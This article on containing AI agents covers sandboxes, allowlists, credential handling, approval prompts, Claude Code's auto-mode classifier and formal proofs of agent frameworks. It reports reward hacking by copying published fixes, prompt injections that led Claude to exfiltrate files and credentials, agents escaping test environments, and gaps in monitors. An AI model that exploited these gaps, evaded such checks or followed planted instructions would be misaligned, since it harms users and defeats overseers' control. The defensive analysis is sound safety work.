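# Containing AI agents: sandboxes, action restrictions, and what agents do where they were never trained

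## What it means to contain an AI agent

Containing an AI agent means limiting its effects by controlling what it can reach or do, rather than by changing its goals. An AI agent is a program in which a machine-learning model, today usually a large language model, repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command, and uses the result to choose the next one. Developers contain agents during training and after release with ordinary computer security tools, such as isolated containers, firewalls and restricted credentials. For decades, containment was mostly a topic for speculation about superintelligence, but it became an engineering problem once companies gave agents access to real files, networks and accounts.

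Developers commonly train bug-fixing agents inside a container, a sealed-off environment for running programs, with no route to the open internet. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, starts every attempt in a fresh isolated environment and gives control of the network rules to a separate process that the agent cannot modify. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a similar set-up, which blocks direct outbound traffic and leaves open only a tunnel back to the training system and a proxy for software packages. At the start of each attempt, a probe tries to connect to three internal cloud addresses that should be unreachable, and the attempt fails if any of them responds. Developers restrict network access because the bugs come from public projects, so the finished fix is often on the web. In an audit of 731 agent runs that *Arctic-SWE* reports, 57% of the "reward hacks" (ways of scoring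 without doing the work) consisted of finding the published fix online and copying it.

Suppose that after training, a misconfigured firewall or a bug in the package proxy gives the agent a network connection. The agent runs a command that uses the network and gets a reply. What determines its next action?

When the firewall leaves a connection open, what the agent does with it depends on how its learning from other situations carries over. Training doesn't settle this directly, because no training attempt ran with the connection open, so good responses were never scored differently from bad ones in that situation. If the connection had been closed, a request to an outside server would have failed regardless of why the agent sent it.

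### Policies and training support

The *state* is the situation at a given step, including the files on disk, the running programs, and whether the network is reachable. The agent observes part of it, mostly as text. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as running a command or editing a file. The *policy* is the learned rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. Researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a when the agent observes s.

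*Reinforcement learning* is the usual way to train a policy to act. The agent attempts a task, an automatic check gives the outcome a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely. For a coding agent, the check is typically whether the repaired program passes its tests.

The *training support* is the set of situations that occur with positive probability during training, {s : P(s) > 0}. *Off-support behaviour* is what the policy does outside that set. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the support as the region from which a learner can ever observe labels, the correct answers attached to training examples. For an agent in reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of the label.

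A situation that is rare in training is different from one that never occurs there. If the firewall fails in one training attempt in a million, the open connection is inside the support, and enough attempts will turn it up. If the firewall never fails, more attempts won't help. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for a learner that has to pick the right yes-or-no rule from a finite list. When every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, there is a sample size that makes the error small with high probability, whichever rule is true. When training leaves some inputs out, there may be no such sample size. They construct cases in which, for every learner and every sample size, there is some true rule for which the error exceeds a fixed amount at least half the time, even though training draws on infinitely many different inputs. The theorems are about labelling inputs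 rather than taking actions, so they apply to agents only by analogy, but the obstacle looks the same.

An agent can still behave badly in situations that its training covered. If the firewall had failed in a few training attempts and the agent had used the opening to copy a published fix, the reward would have reinforced copying. A startup probe like the one in *Arctic-SWE* discards some of these attempts, which keeps them from reinforcing the habit, but the agent also learns nothing about what to do when addresses that should be blocked are reachable.

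Off-support behaviour is not random either. Watanabe (2026), in *The Off-Support Barrier*, observes that two versions of a model can agree on everything in the training data and still differ elsewhere, so the data alone cannot distinguish them. He argues that two such versions can differ in whether the agent escapes its sandbox. But the starting model and the training algorithm still favour some versions over others, and the favoured one may behave quite regularly in new situations. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that learns five-digit addition perfectly and then fails on six digits. Another model with the same perfect record might have learned the general rule, and the five-digit results would not show which model had learned it.

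For a game-playing agent, the support is fairly well defined. If an agent learns to cross a maze in which one door stays locked in every training game, the state "door open" has probability zero, and the agent has no other source of knowledge about doors. The support is much harder to define for a language model. Before any reinforcement learning, the model learned to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web, that includes networking manuals, accounts of break-ins and fiction about machines that escape. It has in some sense read about the open connection many times. Word-for-word matching doesn't help to define the support either, because almost any long session would count as new, so the support depends on which differences one decides to count.

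The model's two kinds of training therefore cover different situations. It has read about situations like the open connection, but it has never acted in one and had the result scored. Reading teaches the model what text tends to follow such a situation, but not which action the developer would approve of, because the text includes both administrators who report faults and intruders who exploit them. For agents built on language models, "off-support" is most useful in the narrower sense of a situation in which training never scored the agent's actions, though even this is a matter of degree.

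### The parts of containment

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which an agent's code and tools run with limited access to files, the network and other systems. An *action restriction* is a rule, enforced outside the policy, that removes, replaces or refuses some of the agent's actions, such as a filter that rejects any command to delete a database. A *permission limit* restricts which credentials, files, hosts or tools the agent may use for a task. For example, an administrator might let the agent read a database but not write to it. The *boundary* separates the effects that containment allows from those it is meant to prevent.

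A restriction in this sense must be enforced outside the policy. Developers often route a program's traffic through a proxy using settings that the program itself reads. An agent with a command line can also read those settings and delete them. *Arctic-SWE* therefore classes such a configuration as "connectivity, not containment" and puts the actual block in the network layer, which the agent's commands cannot reach. An instruction in the prompt that forbids internet use is even further from being a restriction, because it is just another input to the policy.

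A boundary can let harm through in two ways. It may have an *open path*, a gap left by a fault or a misconfiguration, like the connection in the opening case. Or it may work as designed while the actions it permits are enough to do damage. *How we contain Claude across products*, an account by the AI company Anthropic of the sandboxes around its Claude models, gives an example of the second. One product, Claude Cowork, could send traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own servers, which it needs in order to run. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's servers. Because those servers were approved, the sandbox allowed the upload.

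### Containment, alignment and guarantees

*Alignment* is the attempt to shape what an agent aims at, through training, instructions or both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same distinction between alignment and containment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calling them "motivation selection" and "capability control". The reference entry *Motivation selection method* describes the first as influencing what an AI wants to do and the second as restricting what it can do.

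Anthropic distinguishes the environment, which sets a hard limit on what an agent can reach, from training, prompts and automatic filters, which shape only what it tends to do. Those tendencies can be strong and still fail under repeated attack. The company reports that on one benchmark of resistance to planted instructions, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but around 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. If a password never enters the sandbox, however, the agent cannot leak it from there, no matter how many attempts are made. This holds whether an attacker or a careless user prompted the search or the model thought of it on its own.

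Containment is not always better than alignment training, because a firewall needs an exact rule and much of what developers care about can't be reduced to one. A firewall can enforce "no outbound network", but nobody knows how to write "prefer legitimate solutions" in a form it could enforce. Watanabe therefore proposes using alignment training to lower the rate of bad behaviour across situations too varied to list, and using the software around the model to enforce the few rules that are both exact and critical. This seems right as far as it goes, although it leaves open who identifies the critical rules.

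What containment can offer, and alignment so far cannot, is a guarantee that doesn't mention the agent's character. A guarantee consists of a claim, a set of assumptions, and the range of agent behaviour that the claim covers. Let E be an environment with its boundary in force, and A the set of allowed effects. A containment guarantee then has the form:

*for every policy π, all effects of running π in E lie in A.*

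*Containment Verification* (2026) treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action of the recognised types, and proves that the software around it enforces the safety rule whichever action it returns. The proof holds regardless of the AI's capability, training or strategy, but it does not cover effects that reach the world by a route missing from its model of the boundary.

A claim about the agent's conduct, by contrast, concerns only π*, the policy that training produced. The claim is that the effects of running π* stay in A even where the boundary would let other effects through. The evidence comes from tests, which cover only the situations the testers thought of. Extending the claim to an open connection that nobody tested requires an assumption about off-support behaviour, and that assumption is usually the weakest part of the argument.

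### From boxed oracles to working agents

The idea of containment predates AI agents. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed the confinement problem for ordinary programs, and writers on superintelligence later took up a version of it as "AI boxing". Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an AI confinement problem in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. These writers often had in mind an "oracle", a confined machine that only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rated oracles strictly safer than general AIs, but still not particularly safe, because the people who read their answers can still be manipulated.

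Few of these authors expected confinement to work forever. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy thought long-term secure confinement was unlikely but restricted environments were still worth building. Bostrom treated capability control as a supplement to choosing good motives for the AI. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, lists boxing alongside incentives, deliberate limits on the AI's abilities or information, and "tripwires" that shut the system down if they detect a violation. The summary adds that several of these methods may only stall a superintelligence until someone less careful builds another, though it acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic. *Superintelligence 14* quotes Bostrom's conclusion that one should look for the best set of methods for a given situation rather than a single best method.

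Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, moved the discussion towards practical computer security. They used "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" interchangeably for the barriers that stop an AI from tampering with its tests or getting out. The purpose of these barriers was to let researchers test systems that might be unsafe, and they agreed that containment was no long-term solution. They distinguished "heavy" containment, meaning measures fit for a superintelligence, such as allowing a machine to output only a few yes-or-no answers, from "light" containment, meaning firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes, which researchers would accept because they were convenient. Babcock et al. doubted that light measures would suffice against a superintelligent system, and noted that every major sandboxing product they examined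 had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

Agents now work mostly inside what Babcock and colleagues called light containment, and they do far more than answer questions. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues also assumed that researchers could feasibly hide information about the container from the AI, because they would control everything it learned from. That assumption no longer holds for developers who train a model on a large part of the web, since they have given up most of that control.

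For the agents of 2026, some of which have already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, it is useful to ask which guarantees hold for any policy and which depend on how the policy behaves in situations its training didn't cover. This question is narrower than the older one of whether any box could hold a superintelligence. In the opening case, the closed network would have contained any policy as long as the firewall was configured correctly. When that assumption failed, safety depended on a policy that had never been scored in such a situation, although no one had decided to rely on it.

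## How sandboxes, action restrictions and permission limits are built

Developers base containment on two ideas from 1970s computer security. In 1972, James Anderson described the *reference monitor*, a component that checks a program's attempts to use files, devices or other programs. Every attempt must pass through the monitor, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify by reading the code or by formal proof. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*, under which a program should hold only the permissions its job requires, so that an error or an attack does limited damage.

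Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They compare the language model to an untrusted user, and the software that runs the agent to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which grants or rejects requests from programs. In all four open-source agents they tested, the file-access check ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text. That makes Anderson's second condition hard to meet, because the operating system doesn't protect the check from the rest of the program.

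Rules in the agent's prompt do worse, and *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that they meet none of the three conditions. Later text can outweigh such a rule, and nobody can verify in advance whether it will. If the model issues a forbidden command anyway, an enforced rule makes the command fail, whereas an instruction lets it run.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug in a company's billing program. The agent has to read the source code, run the tests, install one package and push the fix to a new branch of the company's repository. Under least privilege, it should be able to do those things and little else.

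### Isolating the process

The agent begins by running the billing program's tests. That command may start dozens of other programs, some written by strangers, so the limits have to cover every process that descends from it.

Linux has several mechanisms for sandboxing programs. *Namespaces* give a group of processes its own view of part of the system, such as the file system, the network or the list of running programs. *GlucoAgent* (2026), a system that forecasts blood glucose, runs each program in fresh namespaces and leaves the network one empty, so the program can't reach the internet. A *system-call filter* rejects the types of request to the kernel that the task doesn't need, which leaves fewer parts of the kernel for an attacker to probe. *Landlock* lets a process give up access to all folders except those on a list, and every process it starts inherits the restriction.

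All three rely on the host machine's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let a process out. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the agent's processes and the host's kernel. A micro virtual machine gives the agent its own complete kernel on virtual hardware. To escape, a process would also need a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. The extra protection slows start-up and uses more memory.

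Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, write down exactly what their sandbox guarantees. Let P be the process that runs the agent's command, together with all its descendants. W is the task's working folder, R a fixed set of system folders, and T a time limit. Then:

- writes(P) ⊆ W
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R
- net(P) = ∅
- wall(P) ≤ T

The command can change files only in the working folder, can read only that folder and the system folders, has no network access, and has a time limit. A launcher first puts the command's process in its own network namespace. The process then gives up the ability to gain privileges, installs the Landlock rules, and runs what the agent wrote. A watchdog in the parent process, outside the sandbox, kills the whole session at the time limit, which was 10 seconds in the experiments.

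These four conditions hold whatever the command is, so they have the form of a guarantee for every policy. They do not protect the contents of W. The Landlock rules let the agent delete files there, because repairing code sometimes requires it, so the agent could delete the billing program's source. The conditions also do not limit memory or the number of processes. Su and Wen therefore add a filter that rejects commands matching patterns for recursive deletion or for a "fork bomb", a program that copies itself until the machine stalls. This protection is much weaker, because the filter matches the command's text and a script with a harmless-looking name can do the same damage.

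Where a limit is enforced also matters. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the timer for a 7,200-second limit runs inside the same container as the agent, so the limit meets Anderson's second condition only if the agent's commands cannot stop the timer.

A sandbox design must also specify what happens when isolation fails to start. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific agents that treats a missing isolation mechanism as an error and does not run the command. Running the command unprotected would be more convenient for the user, but a software fault could then let the agent act outside the sandbox.

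### Files, network and credentials

For the billing task, the operator can make the repository writable and the system folders read-only, and leave everything else out of the sandbox. Leaving files out is safer than blocking them one by one, because a file the operator forgot about stays unreachable. *GlucoAgent* builds its file system this way, starting from nothing. The sandbox contains one input file, a scratch folder, a copy of Python and a basic system, but not the user's home directory, the credentials or the correct answers.

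A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can defeat a path rule by leading out of the permitted folder. Anthropic warns that the software has to follow the link before it checks the path. Files can also take effect before any check is in place. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to read a project's settings at start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could put a command in those settings, and it would run as soon as a developer opened the project. In Anderson's terms, the monitor was sound, but the first access did not pass through it. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read such settings only after the user had accepted the folder.

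The billing agent now has to install its package, so the condition net(P) = ∅ must be dropped, though a training environment can keep it by storing every package locally. The usual replacement is an *allowlist*, a list of addresses that a proxy or firewall outside the sandbox lets traffic reach. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair projects with vulnerable packages, leaves the package registries reachable. It blocks GitHub, which hosts the finished fixes, and three services that offer copies of GitHub's files. Two of the projects fetch material from GitHub during set-up, and the network block is off for those. The only remaining restriction on them is a rule on Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which does not cover downloads through the shell.

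Even a correct allowlist can permit too much, as in Claude Cowork's upload to an attacker's account. Anthropic now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. It fixed this with a proxy that forwards only requests carrying the sandbox's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works.

Pushing the repair to the repository requires a key. If the key sits in a file the agent can read, only the agent's conduct and the network rules keep it from leaking. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-level defences look for departures from the user's request, but here sending the credentials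 was part of the request. Blocking the outside address or the credentials folder would have stopped every attempt.

The safer design keeps the key outside the sandbox, where a separate process attaches it to requests that the operator permits. This stops the agent from stealing the key but not from misusing the access it gives. If the key works for every branch, the agent can still overwrite the company's main branch, so the key's permissions also need to be narrow. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's key store and gives each session a weaker token, which the company can cancel separately.

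### Tool interfaces

Developers can also restrict the form an action takes. A typed tool interface offers a fixed set of operations, each with arguments of a set kind, and software outside the model rejects anything else. *AOrchestra* (2026), a system in which one agent creates others for parts of a task, gives its agents web access only through a search tool and a tool that extracts text from pages. (Researchers who train small agents often use a stricter device, an action mask, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses.)

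For the billing task, a tool that takes a branch name and pushes that branch would be easy to check. But the agent also needs a shell to run the tests, and a shell tool accepts any text as its argument, so checking the argument's type shows only that the command is text.

A general tool of this kind can also bypass the restrictions on other tools. Li and colleagues tested three widely used command-line agents and found that the agents checked file access within individual tools, so a write that the file tool refused could still go through the shell. The file tool's restriction works only if all of the agent's outside effects pass through the checked interface, an assumption called *effect exclusivity*. The remedy is to apply the check at the process level, so that it covers every tool.

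Claude Code's sandbox does that for shell commands and everything they start. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it does not cover the built-in file and web tools, which follow separate permission rules. It also doesn't cover local servers that connect Claude to other programs, or commands that Claude retries outside the sandbox with the permission system's approval. An operator who wants to keep the billing agent out of a folder has to set both the sandbox rules and the permission rules correctly.

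### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic's May 2026 post describes how the company combined these layers in three products. The products differ mainly in how much they rely on the user.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, without anyone having to approve it. The container's files disappear with the session, and the code has no access to the user's computer. Most of the security work went into protecting Anthropic's infrastructure and keeping customers isolated from each other. This setup would be very safe for the billing task but not very useful, because it has no lasting workspace and the repository is elsewhere.

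Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine, with access to their files. At launch it could read freely but asked for approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox, based on bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, that allows writing only in the workspace and turns the network off by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% because most commands no longer needed one. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a planted instruction or a careless click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

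Claude Cowork is for office workers, who cannot be expected to judge shell commands. It uses a full virtual machine, which contains the folder the user selected, a settings folder and nothing else from the host. In the first version, even the loop that calls the model ran inside the machine, so no component could grant an exception. But the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside but still runs code inside, and it judges the loss of security to be small. It also moved local connectors to other programs outside, where administrators have to decide which connectors to trust. This change seems more significant because a connector's effects no longer pass through the virtual machine's boundary.

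Isolation had a drawback for the customers too, because their security software could not inspect the inside of the virtual machine. Anthropic therefore gave administrators event logs that they can retrieve afterwards, but these do not provide live monitoring.

Anthropic reports that, across all three products, the standard components held and the ones it wrote itself failed, most seriously the proxy that enforced the allowlist. This fits Anderson's third condition fairly well. Hypervisors and system-call filters aren't small, but outsiders have attacked and inspected them for years, unlike a new proxy.

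### Approval by a person

Fixed rules can't settle some decisions. For example, whether the billing agent should delete a folder of old build files depends on what the engineer wants and what the folder contains. Many products therefore hold such a command until the user approves it. The hold itself can be an enforced rule, but its value depends on whether the user reads the approval prompt and can tell from it what the command will do.

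Permission prompts often lack the information users need to judge an action. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

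Users also approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic reported an approval rate of about 93% in its May post and 97% in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. An experiment reported alongside these figures is better evidence of how carefully users review commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

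The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the billing engineer would, and the real detection rate may well be higher. This doesn't explain the decline over a session as easily, and the decline fits what other researchers find. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't, which suggests warning people about the risk won't fix the problem.

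*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways for agents to ask for approval less often. An "always allow" button reduces interruptions but expands the agent's permissions in a way users may not notice. Automatic approval inside a sandbox keeps the limits in place if the sandbox is configured correctly.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's other response was to replace the user with a classifier, a second model that labels each proposed action as one to allow or block. This setup, called *auto mode*, has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans since 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier works.

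The agent can read and search files without going through the classifier. It can also make edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Users' own permission rules still apply first, but auto mode suspends the very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the classifier.

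The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and may clear it. More than twenty default rules cover actions such as irreversibly deleting data, sending data to outside services or disabling logs. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the specific action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise a mass deletion of branches on the shared server.

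The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for its action. It also does not receive the tool results, so text that an attacker planted in a web page does not reach it directly. A separate probe scans the tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning for the agent when it finds any.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. That instruction is only a prompt, and *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal. Auto mode also has an enforced limit. It stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

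Auto mode comes much closer to meeting Anderson's conditions than a prompt rule does, but it is still far from a reference monitor. It runs outside the agent, but whole categories of action bypass it. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of monitor still receives text that the agent controls, since the agent writes the commands. Nobody can verify a language model's decisions the way they can verify a short access rule. Anthropic presents auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

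In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as consent. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly approved. Those commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, so the 17% miss rate is probably the better guide to cases like the billing agent's folder.

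Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks that use planted instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The developer Simon Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all of the resistance came from the agent rather than from auto mode.

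Independent tests have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately ambiguous about what the agent could touch. Machine Heart's article on the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports a miss rate of 81% over 128 scenarios and says that many risky changes were file edits, which skip the classifier. The scenarios were built to be hard, so this isn't an estimate of everyday performance. It does show that a check can fail even when all its decisions are correct, because some harmful actions never reach it.

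A deeper limitation of checking a command's text is that the same text can have different effects in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a build command for cleaning up, which deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and the project's whole history in another, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means. The paper's alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a container with no network and records what changes. A model then compares those changes with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

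They ran 682 tasks in which carrying out a request naively causes harm. Of these, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. They used another company's model as auto mode's classifier, so the 14.8% figure measures the design rather than Anthropic's deployed version. Caper assumes that the container holds during the trial run and that the program behaves the same there as it would in a real run. Neither of their benchmarks included an attacker who exploits these assumptions.

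In the same experiment, changing the agent's model made more difference than adding any of the checks tested. The 19.7% figure was for an agent based on GLM-5.3-Flash. With DeepSeek-V3.2 instead, and again no approval, 52.7% of the tasks ended in harm.

### What each layer assumes

Process isolation depends on assumptions about the software and the operator. If those assumptions hold, it works however the agent behaves. The other layers all leave the agent able to take some harmful actions.

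| Layer | Software | Operator or user | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | The kernel, gVisor or hypervisor has no flaw that lets a process out | Isolation covers every command, and nothing runs without it | None while the isolation holds |
| File access | The check follows links and applies to every tool | The sandbox contains only the files that the task needs | The agent does not ruin the files it may change |
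| Network allowlist | All traffic passes through the proxy or firewall | Someone has considered every function at each permitted address | The agent does not misuse those functions |
| Credentials outside the sandbox | The agent cannot reach the process that holds the key | The key's powers match the task | The agent uses the access as the task intends |
| Typed tools | Effect exclusivity: no other route leads to the same effect | Any general tool, such as a shell, has its own limits | The agent chooses harmless arguments among the permitted ones |
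| Approval by a person | The prompt describes the action's real effects | The user reads and understands it | The agent seldom proposes harmful actions, since users miss many |
| Automatic check | The classifier recognises harm, and every risky action reaches it | The lists of trusted services and blocked actions are right | The agent seldom proposes harmful actions and does not search for versions that pass |

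## What can be proved about a boundary whatever the agent does

Process isolation is the only layer of containment that works regardless of what the agent does, and it does so only if the isolation has no flaws. Engineers usually check for flaws with tests and audits. In *Containment Verification*, Royce Moon and Lav Varshney try to replace some of the testing with proof. They verify the *agent framework*, the ordinary program that receives the model's chosen action and carries it out, rather than the model itself.

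### Treating the agent as arbitrary

Moon and Varshney work in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what the code must guarantee and a tool checks that it does. They represent the AI model as a procedure with no body, declared only to return an Action, which is one of a fixed list of actions that the framework recognises. Since the checker has no code to inspect, it must allow for any action on that list at every step, which verification researchers call "havoc".

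A statistical guarantee covers only a stated distribution of inputs, but a havoc proof covers every sequence of actions the agent could produce, so it still holds however the agent behaves on inputs outside that distribution.

### A proof with three actions

Suppose the billing agent's framework offers three actions: read(p) returns the contents of file p, write(p, d) writes data d to file p, and fetch(h) requests a page from host h. The operator supplies a set H of permitted hosts. When the agent calls fetch(h), the framework contacts h if h is in H and otherwise returns a refusal.

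The rule to prove is that the framework never contacts a host outside H. Take any step of any run:

- If the action is read(p), the framework contacts no host, so the step obeys the rule.
- If the action is write(p, d), the same holds.
- If the action is fetch(h) with h in H, the framework contacts a permitted host.
- If the action is fetch(h) with h not in H, the framework contacts nobody.

The agent can take only actions that obey the rule, so every step obeys it, and by induction so does every run. This proof doesn't depend on the agent's goals, training or intelligence.

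The write case needs care because the framework may reload H from a settings file that the agent can write to. The agent could then add a host to the file and fetch from it one step later. The proof therefore needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every action. Here the invariant is that H equals the list the operator supplied. A write preserves it only if the framework prevents the agent from changing the settings file. Attempting the proof is valuable largely because it exposes holes like this one.

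### The soundness theorem

A real framework also has queues, histories and error handling, which make a direct proof by cases unwieldy. Moon and Varshney therefore use an abstract model M, which keeps only what matters for safety, and a concrete model I, which follows the framework's steps in detail. In both, an action a takes the system from state s to state s′ and emits a *boundary event* e, such as a contact with a host. A refused action emits an event with no effect. The safety rule is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on a single step. In the example, it requires that h ∈ H whenever e is a contact with h.

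The concrete model *refines* the abstract one if three conditions hold:

- (R1) The two initial states match.
- (R2) Whenever the states match and the concrete model takes a step on action a, the abstract model can take a step on the same action, with a matching event, so that the new states match too.
- (R3) For every such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies the abstract rule Π_M, the concrete step satisfies the concrete rule Π_I.

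By the soundness theorem, if the concrete model refines the abstract model, and the abstract model obeys Π_M under every possible sequence of actions, then the concrete model obeys Π_I at every step, whatever produces the actions.

Any run of the concrete model can be replayed in the abstract model by feeding it the same actions in order, because the two models start in matching states (R1) and the abstract model can follow at every step (R2). The resulting abstract run is already known to be safe, because havoc covers every abstract run. Each concrete step is therefore safe as well (R3).

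The theorem concerns events in a model. It applies to the real world only if effect exclusivity holds. Moon and Varshney state this as a condition on deployment, and Dafny does not check it.

### PocketFlow and the cost of the proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that represents an agent's work as a graph and follows the edge whose label matches the agent's action. The verified version accepts four kinds of action. Its rule lets the agent read files only under a workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take no more than a set number of steps. After Dafny accepted the proof, its compiler turned the verified loop into Python. They then ran that program on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it allowed only the permitted ones.

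Proofs about software have traditionally required a lot of expert labour. In this study, language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 did the reasoning. There were four runs on two small agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the units in which models process text), and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the graph. Dafny checks the models' proofs, so nobody has to trust them, but it does not check whether the models specified the right things to prove.

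The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct but is not proved. It contains the safety rule, the definitions that match the two models to each other, effect exclusivity, Dafny, and a small piece of code that turns the AI's output into an Action. It does not include the AI, its prompts or its training. Neither model represents timing, concurrency or hardware, so the guarantee does not cover them.

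The proof is real, but it covers a very small system. Moon and Varshney concede that a framework with a general shell action gets only whatever guarantee exists for the shell. The billing agent needs a shell, so a proof could show that every command goes to the sandbox, but the sandbox would have to limit what those commands do.

Some popular agents can add to their own list of actions, so they have no fixed type that a proof could cover. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, lets its agent install "skills" that can include their own programs. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer more than a million of these skills.

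### Effects that bypass the check

Effect exclusivity can fail in ordinary code. Suppose the fetch action uses a standard web library that follows redirects. A permitted host replies that the page has moved, and the library contacts the new address without checking it against H. The proof by cases still holds, because it treats fetch as contacting only one host. To fix this, a programmer has to notice that the library can contact several addresses, and then check each one against H.

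Faults can also lie below the framework. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026. It let an ordinary program take full control of the machine, so an agent able to run code there could have bypassed even a perfectly verified framework. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox underneath, though one that relies on the same kernel may share the flaw.

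A permitted service poses a different problem because it can take further actions on the agent's behalf. When an agent asks a package proxy for a file, the framework records a contact with the proxy, and the proxy then makes requests of its own. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) states that if a confined program calls another program that the user doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. Operators seldom confine a proxy that they installed for convenience. Watanabe recounts that OpenAI's agents reached the open internet in July 2026 through an unknown flaw in a package proxy.

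### Proving the wrong rule

A proof can also succeed without protecting anything. Moon and Varshney found such a case while testing a safeguard in their own method. Normally, the language model that writes the safety rule can't see the framework's code, so that it won't just describe what the code already does. For comparison, they ran the process again with the code visible.

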